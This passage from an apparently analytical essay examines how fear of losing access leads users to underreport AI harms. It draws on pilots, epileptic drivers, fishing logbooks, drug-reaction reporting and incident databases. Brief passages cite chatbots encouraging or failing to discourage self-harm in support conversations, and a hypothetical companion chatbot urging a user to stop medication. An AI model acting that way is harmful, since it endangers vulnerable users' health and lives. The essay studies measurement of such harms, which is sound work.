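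Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) formalize this condition in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They want to find groups that a system harms unusually often, using only the complaints people send in. Their *report-to-incidence ratio* is the number of reports divided by the number of harms. If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the average, then its risk of harm is at least β/*b* times the average risk.

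System B's users make up half of all users in the invented comparison and send 71% of the reports, so β is 1.43. Dai and colleagues set *b* at 1.25 in one illustration, which means that no group's ratio is more than 25% above the average. An analyst who assumed the same here would conclude that B's users suffer at least 14% more harm than average, when they suffer a third less. The correct value of *b*, about 2.14, gives the right answer, but no one can learn that value from the reports. Dai and colleagues note that reporting rates can't be estimated directly from such data.

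American crash data have a similar problem, though it comes from differences in what companies know rather than from what drivers hide. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was in use. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to get in touch. The company that monitors its product most closely can therefore look the most dangerous. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) lists Tesla, Honda and Subaru as the companies with the most reported crashes, but does not adjust for the number of cars or the miles they drove.

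AI developers are equally hard to rank. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that an observed difference is consistent with a wider range of true differences when a larger share of incidents goes unreported.

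### When reports fall after a crackdown

Suppose the provider of a hypothetical system A starts suspending accounts after harmful conversations. Users grow afraid to report harm, and the probability that a harmed user reports it falls from 1% to 0.4%. The system is unchanged and still harms 2,000 people, but reports drop from 20 to 8, so harm seems to have fallen by 60%.

The public would also see 8 reports if the suspensions had cut the number of harms to 800 and users had remained as willing to report as before. In either case, the provider could sincerely claim that its policy had worked. If a provider instead made reporting safer and 5% of harmed users reported, reports would rise to 100 and the system would seem five times as dangerous as before.

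Underreporting can hide a rise in crime. Secure Communities, an American programme that involved local police in detecting unauthorised immigrants, made people in immigrant communities more afraid of deportation. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026) found that Hispanic victims became less likely to report crimes to the police, while offending against Hispanic people rose. The two changes offset each other, so the number of reported crimes stayed the same, and anyone relying on police records would have concluded that the programme had made no difference.

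Researchers could separate the two changes because the National Crime Victimization Survey asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them to the police. According to NBER's *Increased Immigration Enforcement and the Public Safety of Hispanics*, Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst used this survey to show that Hispanic victims became 30% less likely to report crimes. The Cato Institute's summary of the research adds that reporting by other victims did not change, so a general loss of interest in reporting probably doesn't explain the drop.

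*Community Engagement and Public Safety* also attributes the increase in offending to the drop in reporting, and calculates that a 10% decline in reporting raises offending by 7.9%. Something similar could happen with AI, since a company that hears about fewer faults may fix fewer of them. Concealment would then raise the base rate as well as hide it. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and a suspended account is a much smaller threat than deportation, so the crime figures can't be applied to AI.

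### Severe harms and mild ones

In a hypothetical example, an AI system causes 990 mild harms and 10 severe ones. If mild harms have a 1% chance of reaching the public record and severe harms have a 60% chance, the record will contain about 10 mild cases and 6 severe ones. Severe cases then make up about 38% of the record but 1% of all cases. Someone who correctly estimated the total at 1,000 harms and applied the 38% to it would expect 380 severe cases instead of 10.

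Public databases of AI harms probably underrepresent the harms that users conceal, because they depend on news and court cases. Jiao and colleagues expect them to undercount subtle persuasion, lasting emotional disturbance and dependence.

Concealment to keep access can have the opposite effect, because users have the most reason to hide alarming events. If each of the 10 severe harms has only a 0.5% chance of reaching the record, there is a 95% chance that the record contains no severe cases.

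Which of these happens depends largely on who else can see the harm. Relatives, doctors or the police usually learn of a death, whatever the user would have wanted. But if a companion chatbot urges a user to stop taking their medication and the user ignores it, nobody else knows. Users can therefore most easily hide severe near misses, which could have warned others before anyone was hurt.

Reports that reach the authorities can also leave out how severe the harm was. NHTSA had received reports of 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems by May 2022, but knew how badly people were hurt in only 98 of them. Eleven of those 98 involved a death or a serious injury. That is 11% of the crashes with a known severity, but it would be 3% of all the crashes if nobody was killed or seriously injured in the other 294.

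### Silence as evidence

A lack of reports, which people often take as a sign that a system is safe, is weaker evidence of safety when they would have been less likely to hear of a harm.

Suppose a new system has caused either 100 hidden harms or 10, and each harm independently has the same chance of becoming public. The table shows the probability that none becomes public. All figures are invented.

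| Chance that each harm becomes public | Silence if there were 100 harms | Silence if there were 10 harms | How strongly silence favours 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 60% | about 100 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 99.0% | about 1.1 to 1 |
| Either 5% or 0.1%, equally likely | 45.5% | 79.4% | about 1.7 to 1 |

If each harm has a 5% chance of becoming public, someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be 99% confident in the safer one after seeing no public reports. If the chance is 0.1%, they should be only 52% confident, barely more than before.

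The last row is closest to the position of an outsider, who doesn't know whether users are hiding harms. An even chance that they are reduces the evidence for safety from 100:1 to less than 2:1, because widespread concealment would explain the silence as well as a safe system would.

Driverless cars make it possible to check news-based incident records, because California requires companies testing the cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the news-based AIID. The AIID had no incident involving a driverless car in 46 of the 85 months compared, although the state had collision reports for every month. Abraham and colleagues therefore call a period without recorded incidents "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn that it does not guarantee an absence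 of harm.

A company can miss even a fatal crash that it is responsible for reporting. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other a month later, when investigators contacted it.

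### Do stable biases cancel out?

If nobody can recover the true level of harm from reports, analysts might still be able to tell whether it is rising or falling. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than absolute figures when the data are poor. Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. The number of harms on record in any period is the true number multiplied by the reporting probability.
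2. The analyst uses the same sources, definitions and methods in both periods.
3. The biases that determine the reporting probability are therefore the same in both periods.
4. Dividing the later count by the earlier one cancels the reporting probability and leaves the true change in harm.
5. An estimate of the trend can therefore be accurate even if both counts are far too low.

The fourth step is correct, and epidemiologists rely on the same fact. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) shows that if health authorities detect a constant fraction of infections, recorded cases grow at the same rate as infections early in an outbreak, because every count is smaller by the same proportion.

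The same property makes the level of harm hard to estimate. In *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, Mielke and Christiansen (2023) prove that, for a standard family of epidemic models, researchers can't determine a constant level of under-reporting from the usual outbreak data. They need another source, such as antibody tests on blood donors or a large random sample.

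The weak point is the third step, which doesn't follow from the second. An analyst can keep their own methods fixed, but they can't keep users equally willing to report. The general relation is

change in reports = true change in harm × change in reporting probability

where each change is the later figure divided by the earlier one. The last term equals 1 only if the reporting probability stays the same. For the invented system A it was 0.4, because the provider's suspensions had frightened users, and an analyst with a perfectly consistent method would have announced a 60% improvement. Mengesha and colleagues limit their claim to stable biases and a fixed measurement protocol, so this is a case that their argument does not cover. It is an important one, however, because companies tend to restrict a system after its harms become known. Willingness to report is then likely to change at the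 same time as the system does, which is exactly when people want to compare the periods before and after.

Abraham and colleagues make such a comparison for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Their adjusted measure of incidents dropped sharply after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, and they concluded that early action by platforms had reduced the risk. That may be true, but the measure came from the AIID, and they say elsewhere that their deepfake results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure. The same drop could appear if the policy changed what people posted openly or what journalists noticed.

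Mengesha and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their main case study, on chatbots and self-harm, because they do not rely on user reports. They combined OpenAI's published figures on how its models respond with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. They estimate that in 2024 American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of them, or 60%. For 2025, they estimate about 4 million such responses in 12 million conversations, or 33%. If an analyst had found the same fall in the rate using only user reports, a 44% drop in the probability of reporting would have explained all of it.

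The second step can also fail. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a drop in the AIID's intake of reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not to fewer incidents. Even the direction of a trend can depend on the measure. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* cites an increase in AIID incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

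Abraham and colleagues also tested whether news-based trends match the real ones. If journalists had covered a constant share of California's collisions, the AIID's monthly figures should have risen and fallen with the state's. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Allowing for delays in reporting raised it to 0.20 at most. They then used the same rules to sort the months in each series into phases, such as rapid expansion. The two series agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

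This is good evidence that trends in driverless-car safety can't be read directly from the AIID, but it does not show that anyone became less willing to report. The AIID never had more than four of these incidents in a month, so chance would have weakened the match between the two sources even if coverage had been constant. The sources also record different things, since companies must report minor bumps to the state, but these rarely make the news.

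A trend is still useful if analysts know which way the bias is moving. If a provider starts punishing users and reports rise anyway, fear of punishment cannot explain the increase. The true increase may be larger than the recorded one, unless something else has made people more likely to report.

### When the record overstates risk

The simple identity treats every report as true. Dai and colleagues allow for false ones by adding a second term:

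reports per user = base rate × chance that a harmed user reports + (1 − base rate) × chance that an unharmed user reports

False reports can easily outnumber true ones when harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 of its million users, and 5% of those harmed report it, giving 50 true reports. If just 1 in 10,000 of the other users wrongly blames the chatbot for harm, they add about 100 false reports. Two-thirds of the reports are then wrong, but the total of 150 is still far below the 1,000 harms that occurred. The total would be too high only if false reports outnumbered the 950 harms that went unreported.

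Duplicates inflate counts even when every report is accurate. A single crash could lead to an initial report to NHTSA, a follow-up after ten days and further updates. The supplier of the driver-assistance system might have to report it too. NHTSA said in its 2022 summary that the overall number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric". The agency has since changed its rules to reduce duplicates.

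Composite stories, which describe a pattern instead of a single event, can inflate estimates much more. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for their case study, they found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model then estimated how many harms each entry described. The total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two composite entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Only six of the 12 entries concerned individual people. Even the highest total is less than 3% of the 4 million harmful conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated from usage figures.

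Some entries may not belong in a database of harms. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked at six entries from 2024 in the AIAAIC repository and doubted whether three were incidents. One was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. The repository also collects controversies, so these entries may fit its rules, but a researcher who counted them as harms would overstate the total.

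Media attention can cause a surge in reports. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports of adverse reactions per month before any news coverage, and 79 per month during four months in which television news covered patients' complaints. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 per month.

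MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect come to feel it or blame the drug for symptoms they would have had anyway. Officials said the two versions were pharmaceutically identical. The patients' distress may have been real even if the new version did not cause it. MacKrill and colleagues also cite estimates that fewer than 10% of adverse drug reactions are reported to national databases. A database can therefore contain many mistaken reports and still miss most real reactions.

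A similar surge occurred in France in 2017, when a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox came on the market amid heavy media coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, most of them involving the new formula, and researchers looked for a pharmacological explanation but found none. News about AI could have the same effect. After a widely publicised case of a chatbot encouraging self-harm, other families may reasonably ask whether a chatbot contributed to their own tragedy. Correct and mistaken reports will then enter the record at about the same time.

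Lawsuits raise the same question of cause. The AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm, so a claim can enter the database before any court has decided whether the AI system was responsible. Leaving out every unproven claim would also leave out many true ones that end in a settlement or never reach a judgment.

### Opposite biases in one index

Over-reporting and under-reporting can both affect the same figures. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether advanced AI was becoming more reliable per unit of use. They built an incident index from AIID entries, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a usage index from business spending and the numbers of users, messages and units of text processed. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index rose 19-fold, so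 the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

Trout and colleagues describe two opposing biases in the AIID figures. Growing public interest in AI leads journalists and volunteers to record more incidents, which makes harm seem to grow faster than it does. But as AI becomes routine, each failure attracts less coverage, which makes harm seem to grow more slowly. They suspect that under-reporting has a much larger effect than growing interest, but they measure neither.

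If they are right, the fall in the ratio exaggerates the improvement. We can roughly estimate by how much if we treat the whole index as a count of reports. If the reporting probability halved over the two years, the true rate of harm per unit of use fell by about 60%, not 80%. If the reporting probability fell by 80%, the true rate did not improve at all. If attention had the larger effect and the reporting probability doubled, the true rate fell by 90%.

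Trout and colleagues checked their result by leaving out one or two of the data sources at a time, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception was largely due to missing data. A single unusual source is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the check can't detect a bias that all the sources share, such as a growing reluctance to disclose failures. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that companies using AI have reputational reasons to keep failures quiet, and that nobody knows how often AI fails in those settings.

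The index also includes company disclosures, such as the number of accounts that Anthropic banned, and counts each ban as if it were an incident. The number of bans depends partly on how hard the company looks for violations. Users also fear being banned when they decide whether to report a harm, so a stricter policy could increase the number of bans in the index while reducing the number of harms that users make public.

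## Measured concealment among pilots, drivers, fishers and patients

An airline pilot who admits to depression can lose the right to fly, a driver who admits to a seizure can lose a licence, and a fisher who records a drowned dolphin can contribute to the closure of a fishing ground. Their motives for concealment are much like those of an AI user who hides a harm to keep a system. Researchers have tried to measure how often such people stay silent, but most of the evidence comes from anonymous surveys, which count only the people willing to admit that they hid something. Cameras on fishing boats provide a better check because they record what comes up in the net whether or not the crew writes it down.

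### Pilots and the medical certificate

In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his airliner. He had been severely depressed for several weeks and had not told the airline, as Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues recount in *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (2025). Airline pilots must renew a medical certificate every year, and the European regulator treats anxiety and depressive disorders as grounds for suspending it. An anxious or depressed pilot therefore has good reason to be wary of the aeromedical examiner, the doctor who decides whether to renew the certificate.

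Percheron and colleagues sent an anonymous online questionnaire to every member of France's main pilots' union in September and October 2022, and analysed 1,220 replies. France had 7,642 active airline pilots in 2018 and the union represents about 77% of them, so roughly one member in five took part.

Of the 1,220 pilots, 346 (28%) said they did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. Another 626 answered no, and 248 left the question blank. The share who were afraid was 36% of those who answered, and would be 49% of the whole sample if everyone who skipped the question was afraid too.

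On another question, 659 pilots (54.0%) said they would report their symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career. Some of them would have told the examiner anyway, so the share that a guarantee would persuade is smaller than 54%. Another 188 would not report even with a guarantee, perhaps because they were embarrassed or didn't believe any guarantee would hold. The remaining 373, almost a third of the sample, gave no answer.

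The pilots also completed a standard scale of anxiety symptoms over the past week. Their scores show who was hiding what.

| Anxiety score | Afraid to tell the examiner | Not afraid | Share afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disorder | 184 | 509 | 27% |
| Suspected disorder | 78 | 77 | 50% |
| Confirmed disorder | 83 | 39 | 68% |

The pilots with the most to report were the least willing to report it. Percheron and colleagues found that the link between anxiety and silence persisted after they adjusted for fatigue, isolation and several other factors. If every pilot who was afraid stayed silent and the rest told the truth, examiners would hear of only 39 of the 122 confirmed disorders among these 970 pilots. Scaling up the 39 cases to allow for the 36% of all pilots who hid their symptoms would give about 61, half the true number.

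These figures may be skewed because pilots who had struggled with their mental health may have been keener to answer the survey, or more afraid to. A high score on a short questionnaire is not a diagnosis, although the scale's category names include the word "confirmed". Percheron and colleagues had no record of what any pilot had told an examiner, and many pilots without symptoms could only say what they would do if they had them. The link between symptoms and concealment could run in both directions, since keeping a secret from an examiner may make a pilot anxious.

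Some pilots did disclose their distress. In the previous year, 114 had seen a psychiatrist or psychologist about a psychological problem and 71 had seen a general practitioner, but only 21 had gone to an occupational physician or an aeromedical examiner. Talking to a psychiatrist, psychologist or general practitioner carried less risk to their certificates.

*Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* (Minoretti, 2025) reviews similar research from other countries. In a study of 3,765 civilian pilots in the United States, 56.1% had avoided health care for fear of losing their medical certification, and 26.8% had misreported or withheld information on a health questionnaire for the same reason. In a Canadian study of 1,405 pilots, 46% had avoided or delayed care for a symptom. Avoiding care hides more than lying on a form does, because a pilot who never sees a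 doctor leaves no medical record, whereas one who lies to an examiner may still have told the truth to a family doctor who kept notes.

The similarity between the American 26.8% and the French 28.3% is probably a coincidence. The American pilots described what they had done about their health in general, while the French pilots described what they were unwilling to disclose about their psychological symptoms.

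Minoretti also reports that anonymous studies tend to find more depressive symptoms among pilots than official medical examinations do. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't require pilots to admit that they hid anything. It can still mislead if depressed pilots are more likely than other pilots to answer a survey about depression.

Assurances of confidentiality may not be enough to change this. In a study based on in-depth interviews with 21 airline pilots, all of them hesitated to disclose psychological symptoms despite formal assurances. Of the 21, 81% were unwilling to use support from an employer or regulator because they worried it could lead to disclosure. Many mentioned colleagues who had spoken up and lost their licences. Such stories could make pilots overestimate the risk of disclosing, since stories about colleagues who disclosed a problem and kept flying are less memorable.

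### Aircrew with other reasons for silence

Research on Israeli military aircrew suggests that fear is a less common reason for silence. For *The prevalence of medical symptoms in military aircrew* (2017), Gordon, Erlich and Carmon gave aviators an anonymous list of symptoms at their yearly medical examination in 2012 and 2013, to complete and return to a sealed container. Of the 323 men whose answers they analysed, 62.5% had experienced at least one symptom in the previous month. Gordon and colleagues thought it unlikely that fear of being grounded had distorted the answers. In an earlier study of theirs, most aviators who did not report symptoms to a physician gave reasons other than this fear, such as thinking the symptoms unimportant or not having time to look into them. Gordon and colleagues give no percentages for this finding.

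The Israeli result is compatible with the French survey because the complaints were so different. The Israeli aviators mostly had back pain, respiratory symptoms such as a runny nose, and fatigue. Only six reported depression and one anxiety. Someone with a runny nose has little to gain from seeing a doctor, and may never consider the consequences of doing so. A frightened minority could still be hiding most of the serious complaints, even if most silence about minor ones is harmless.

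Gordon and colleagues also belonged to the military's own medical corps, and some aviators may have been cautious when filling out a form handed out at the examination that determines whether they fly. The aviators reported less fatigue over a month (21.4%) than Swedish civilian aircrew had reported over a week (30.9%). Gordon and colleagues attributed the generally lower rates to differences in methods and in the people studied, including the selection of military aviators for fitness, but reticence would have produced the same gap.

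### Drivers with epilepsy

California requires doctors to tell the state about patients who lose consciousness, and the state can suspend those patients' driving licences. The American Academy of Neurology's *Mandatory Reporting of Seizures Can Have Negative Impact* (2003) describes a survey of patients under this law. A team led by the neurologist Kamala Rodrigues gave an anonymous questionnaire to all adult patients of Stanford University's epilepsy clinic, and 207 of 402 returned it. Of those who answered the questions on concealment, 8.6% said they had hidden information about their seizures from their doctor for fear of losing their licence, and 19% said they had considered doing so.

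These shares are lower than the pilots', perhaps because the patients had less to lose. Only 44% of the respondents were driving at the time, and few people depend on driving as much as pilots depend on flying. The patients also depended on their doctor to control the seizures, so hiding one could lead to worse treatment. But nearly half the clinic's patients did not reply, and someone who hides seizures from a clinic may well ignore its questionnaire. The survey also missed anyone who had left the clinic to avoid being reported.

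Patients whose licence had previously been suspended for medical reasons were more likely to have concealed information or considered doing so (21 of 62, or 34%) than those without a previous suspension (12 of 79, or 15%). They may have learned from the suspension how much they stood to lose. They may also have had more seizures and therefore had more to hide.

Rodrigues argued that California should consider replacing the duty to report with a voluntary system. She pointed out that four in five patients said they would stop driving after a seizure whether or not the law required a report. But stated intentions are weak evidence of how patients behave. A systematic review cited by MedLink, an online neurology reference, found that up to 39% of people with epilepsy drove in violation of restrictions. Her survey also had no comparison group. Patients in states without such a law can lose their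 licences too, so the 8.6% cannot all be attributed to the duty to report.

The British researchers Dalrymple and Appleby compared what patients with epilepsy told their general practitioner with what the same patients wrote in an anonymous questionnaire, and found that some had hidden recent seizures from the doctor. This design is stronger than a survey like the one at Stanford, which depends on people recognising and admitting that they concealed something. Comparing two accounts by the same person lets researchers find the discrepancy themselves, though it still misses people who give the same false account twice.

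*Self-reported sleepiness in the context of fitness-to-drive* (Ayeni, Beghal and colleagues, 2019) tried to measure directly whether drivers report less sleepiness when they fear losing their licence, and found no effect. Sleep clinics in Britain ask patients to rate how likely they are to doze off in eight everyday situations, which gives a total score from 0 to 24. In 2017, the researchers had 122 patients at a London hospital complete this questionnaire before seeing the doctor. After the consultation, they told the patients that the licensing agency might use such scores to decide whether they could drive, and asked them to complete it again. The median score was 8 both times.

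This result is evidence against the idea that people understate their symptoms whenever a licence is at stake. The average score fell by 0.11 points, and with 122 patients the study could probably have detected a fall of more than about 0.6. Seven patients moved from "sleepy" to "not sleepy" and four moved the other way, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The design made concealment awkward, however, because the patients had filled in the same form less than an hour earlier and would have had to contradict their own answers to hide their sleepiness. Some may have known the rules beforehand and understated their sleepiness both times. Only 94 of the 122 patients held a licence. A fairer test would randomly assign some patients to hear the warning before they first complete the form, and would also measure sleepiness objectively.

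### When a duty to report makes people hide

Researchers have compared places with and without a reporting law to see whether it does more good than harm, which surveys of individual patients can't show. MedLink describes a retrospective survey of people with epilepsy in two Canadian provinces, only one of which required doctors to report them. The provinces did not differ significantly in accidents, either over the patients' lifetimes or in the previous year.

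One possible explanation is that the law took some dangerous drivers off the road but led others to hide their seizures and go without treatment, and the two effects cancelled out. The law may also have had little effect of any kind, or have prevented too few accidents for a survey of this kind to detect. The survey also relied on patients to remember and admit their own crashes.

Tolchin, Krauss and colleagues (2025) weighed this and other evidence in *Seizures, Driver Licensure, and Medical Reporting Update*, a joint position statement by the American Academy of Neurology, the American Epilepsy Society and the Epilepsy Foundation of America. They conclude that requiring doctors to report patients does not reduce accidents, but makes patients more likely to drive without a licence and to withhold information from their doctors. They drew the same conclusion from research on other conditions.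 In an Australian survey, a significant minority of drivers said they would lie or look for a more lenient doctor to avoid a mandatory report.

They recommend that the law allow doctors to report a dangerous driver but not require it, and protect doctors from being sued whichever they choose. Patients would still have to report their own seizures to the licensing authority. The argument is that patients will tell a doctor more if reporting is left to the doctor's discretion, and that the doctor can persuade some of them to stop driving without any report.

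*Reporting Requirements, Confidentiality, and Legal Immunity for Physicians* describes past findings as mixed, with some studies linking doctors' reports to fewer crashes and traffic violations. Reuters' *Warnings to at-risk drivers reduce vehicle crashes* covered research on patients whose doctors had formally warned them they were unfit to drive. A year after the warning, their risk of a crash had fallen by 45%, from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 367. The researchers had no data on how much these patients drove, so they could not tell whether the patients drove more safely or just drove less. Some of the fall might also have happened without a warning, if doctors tend to warn patients during unusually bad spells.

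These findings are compatible because they concern different people. Doctors can warn only the patients whose condition they know about. A warning may make those patients much safer, but the prospect of being reported leads other patients to hide their seizures, so they never receive one. A study of warned patients leaves out this second group. To find the overall effect, researchers would have to count crashes among everyone with the condition, including people no doctor has diagnosed.

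Tolchin and colleagues also point to lighter penalties as a way to reduce concealment without promising anyone immunity. Many American states bar people from driving for a fixed period after a seizure. Arizona cut this period from twelve months to three, and they conclude, mainly from research on that change, that longer universal bans do not seem to reduce crashes or deaths. They add that shorter bans, adjusted to the individual patient, may increase compliance. In the inequality for AI users, a temporary suspension reduces what a person expects to lose by speaking, even if the chance of a suspension stays the same.

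### Cameras on fishing boats

Fishers in many countries must keep logbooks of what they catch, including fish they throw back and protected animals that die in their gear. A regulator that learns of too many dead dolphins may restrict fishing for the whole fleet, so a skipper who leaves a death out of the logbook protects other crews' livelihoods as well as their own.

In 2015, Australia began to require cameras on boats in several fisheries. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery et al., 2019) compared logbooks from before and after the change. With cameras aboard, fishers recorded more discarded fish and more encounters with protected animals, most clearly in the tuna fishery off the east coast. After boats in New Zealand began to carry cameras, reported captures rose about sevenfold for dolphins and more than threefold for albatrosses.

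A rise in logbook entries could mean that crews reported more of what they caught or that they caught more. As with reports of AI harms, the two effects multiply, and the table shows combinations that would produce the sevenfold rise for dolphins. The last column is an upper limit, because crews may still have missed some captures after the cameras arrived.

| If true captures | the chance of an entry rose | and earlier logbooks held at most |
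|---|---|---|
| halved | 14-fold | 7% of captures |
| stayed the same | 7-fold | 14% of captures |
| doubled | 3.5-fold | 29% of captures |

Better reporting is the more likely explanation for the sevenfold rise. A camera gives a crew no reason to catch more dolphins and some reason to avoid them more carefully. If crews did become more careful, they caught fewer dolphins than before, and the earlier logbooks were even less complete than the rise suggests.

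Other explanations are possible. Dolphins may have become more common where the boats work, or the fleet may have moved. If cameras went first to the boats most likely to catch dolphins, comparing those boats with the whole fleet's earlier average would exaggerate the change. Dolphin captures are also rare, so a large ratio can come from a small number of animals.

Comparing logbooks cannot settle the question for the years before the cameras, because nobody filmed those hauls. For later hauls, reviewers can measure how much the crew left out by comparing each logbook entry with the footage. But those crews know that someone may check, so the comparison is weak evidence about crews on boats without cameras, who can omit things more freely.

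Crews may have skipped some entries because the paperwork was tedious, or because an animal fell out of the net before anyone noticed it, rather than to protect the fishery. A camera makes any omission riskier, so the rise in entries measures under-reporting from all causes. The share due to fear of restrictions could be large or small.

### Patients and drug reactions

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from medicine, but it mostly reflects ordinary failure to report rather than deliberate concealment. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of harmful reactions reported to official monitoring systems with the number that researchers found or expected by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

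Doctors and other health professionals make many of the reports to such systems, and they risk little loss of access by reporting. A busy doctor may not connect a rash with a drug, may assume that the regulator already knows about the reaction, or may never fill in the form.

A patient may have a motive closer to that of AI users. Someone whose painkiller works well may not mention its side effects, for fear that the doctor will stop prescribing it. Participants in a drug trial could do the same to stay on a treatment that seems to help. The 94% figure does not measure how often this happens, because it includes reports missing for any reason, including those that doctors failed to file after patients told them about side effects.

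The estimate is also a poor basis for correcting other figures. If 94% of reactions go unreported, the true total is about 17 times the number of reports. But in the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, which implies multipliers from about 6 to 50 within a single field.

### What carries over to AI users

The French survey gives the clearest reason to expect AI users to hide serious harms more often than trivial ones. Pilots with severe symptoms had the most to fear from an examiner, as users with alarming transcripts do from a provider. If the pattern holds, asking users only whether they have ever kept quiet about a chatbot's behaviour will understate the problem. Researchers would also need to ask what happened, to compare concealment of mild and severe events.

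Users may also be more open with people who cannot take the system away. A companion chatbot's user might tell a therapist what they would never tell the company, as pilots told psychologists what they kept from their examiners. Researchers could measure the difference with the British epilepsy design, by asking the same users what they had reported to the provider and what had really happened. This would work less well when users would share the loss, because those who realized that a published study could lead the company to change the chatbot might hide the harm from researchers too.

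The experience with driving laws is a warning for anyone designing a duty to report AI harms. If a law required therapists or teachers to pass on what they heard about a chatbot, some users would stop confiding in them. A duty on AI companies is different because the company would be reporting on its own product, but it could still discourage complaints if users thought each one would go to a regulator. The driving evidence can't show how many people would react this way, but it is a reason for lawmakers to measure what happens to voluntary reports as well as count the mandatory ones.

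A pilot who loses a medical certificate loses a livelihood, but most AI users can open another account or switch to a rival product. Most users also have to guess what a provider will do, while pilots can look up which conditions lead to suspension. Users who guess that reports have no consequences will speak more freely than pilots, but those who have seen a favourite model withdrawn may be more guarded, as the patients with suspended licences were.

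People also have different things to hide. Pilots and drivers conceal facts about their own bodies and minds from an examiner whose job is to decide whether they are dangerous, whereas a user who reports that a chatbot gave bad advice is describing a fault in a product. Pilots and drivers are therefore a closer match for users who hide their distress from ChatGPT to avoid being switched to another model.

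These studies also provide little evidence about shared loss, because the surveys asked people only about their own licences and certificates. A career guarantee for pilots, like aviation's confidential reporting system for safety incidents, protects only the individual who reports. Tolchin and colleagues note that some American states have passed or changed driving laws after a single tragic accident, so a driver with epilepsy could reasonably fear that one publicised crash would affect all drivers with the condition.

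Fishers most resemble AI users who fear a shared loss, because their reports can lead to restrictions on a whole fleet. Cameras on boats changed what fishers recorded by making omissions easier to detect, even though the fear of restrictions remained. For AI systems, the closest equivalent is the provider's usage records. But the provider has its own reasons to conceal harm, so an independent party would need to be able to check those records, as reviewers check the footage from a boat.

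None of these studies provides a figure that can be used to estimate total AI harms from reported ones. The stakes differ, and most of the percentages measure the share of people who hid something, while an analyst needs the share of events that went unreported. If 91 of 100 patients have one seizure each and report it, and the other 9 have ten each and report none, only 9% of the patients conceal anything, but about half of the 181 seizures go unreported. If those 9 patients had one seizure each instead, 9% of seizures would go unreported. Heavy users of a chatbot have more conversations in which something can go wrong, and they may also be the most anxious to keep it, so the share of harms concealed could be much higher than the share of users who conceal them.

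## Statistical corrections for missing reports

*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) explains that estimating a total from recorded cases amounts to estimating the probability that a case is recorded. For AI harms, this is the reporting probability, which incident databases do not provide.

Statisticians try to estimate the number of unreported harms from the overlap between lists of known cases, from the people who do respond, from data on other populations, or from surveys that disguise individual answers. All of these methods rely on assumptions about the people who stay silent, and many of those assumptions fail when users conceal harms to keep their access to an AI system.

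### Overlapping lists

Capture–recapture began as a way to count wild animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, then catches a second batch and counts the marks. Epidemiologists do the same with two lists of cases. If one list has *A* cases, the other has *B*, and *M* cases are on both, then

estimated total = A × B ÷ M

Suppose one list of AI harms has 200 entries, another has 150, and 30 harms are on both. The second list contains 15% of the harms on the first. If its 150 entries are also 15% of all harms, the total is 1,000. The two lists name 320 different harms, so 680 would be on neither.

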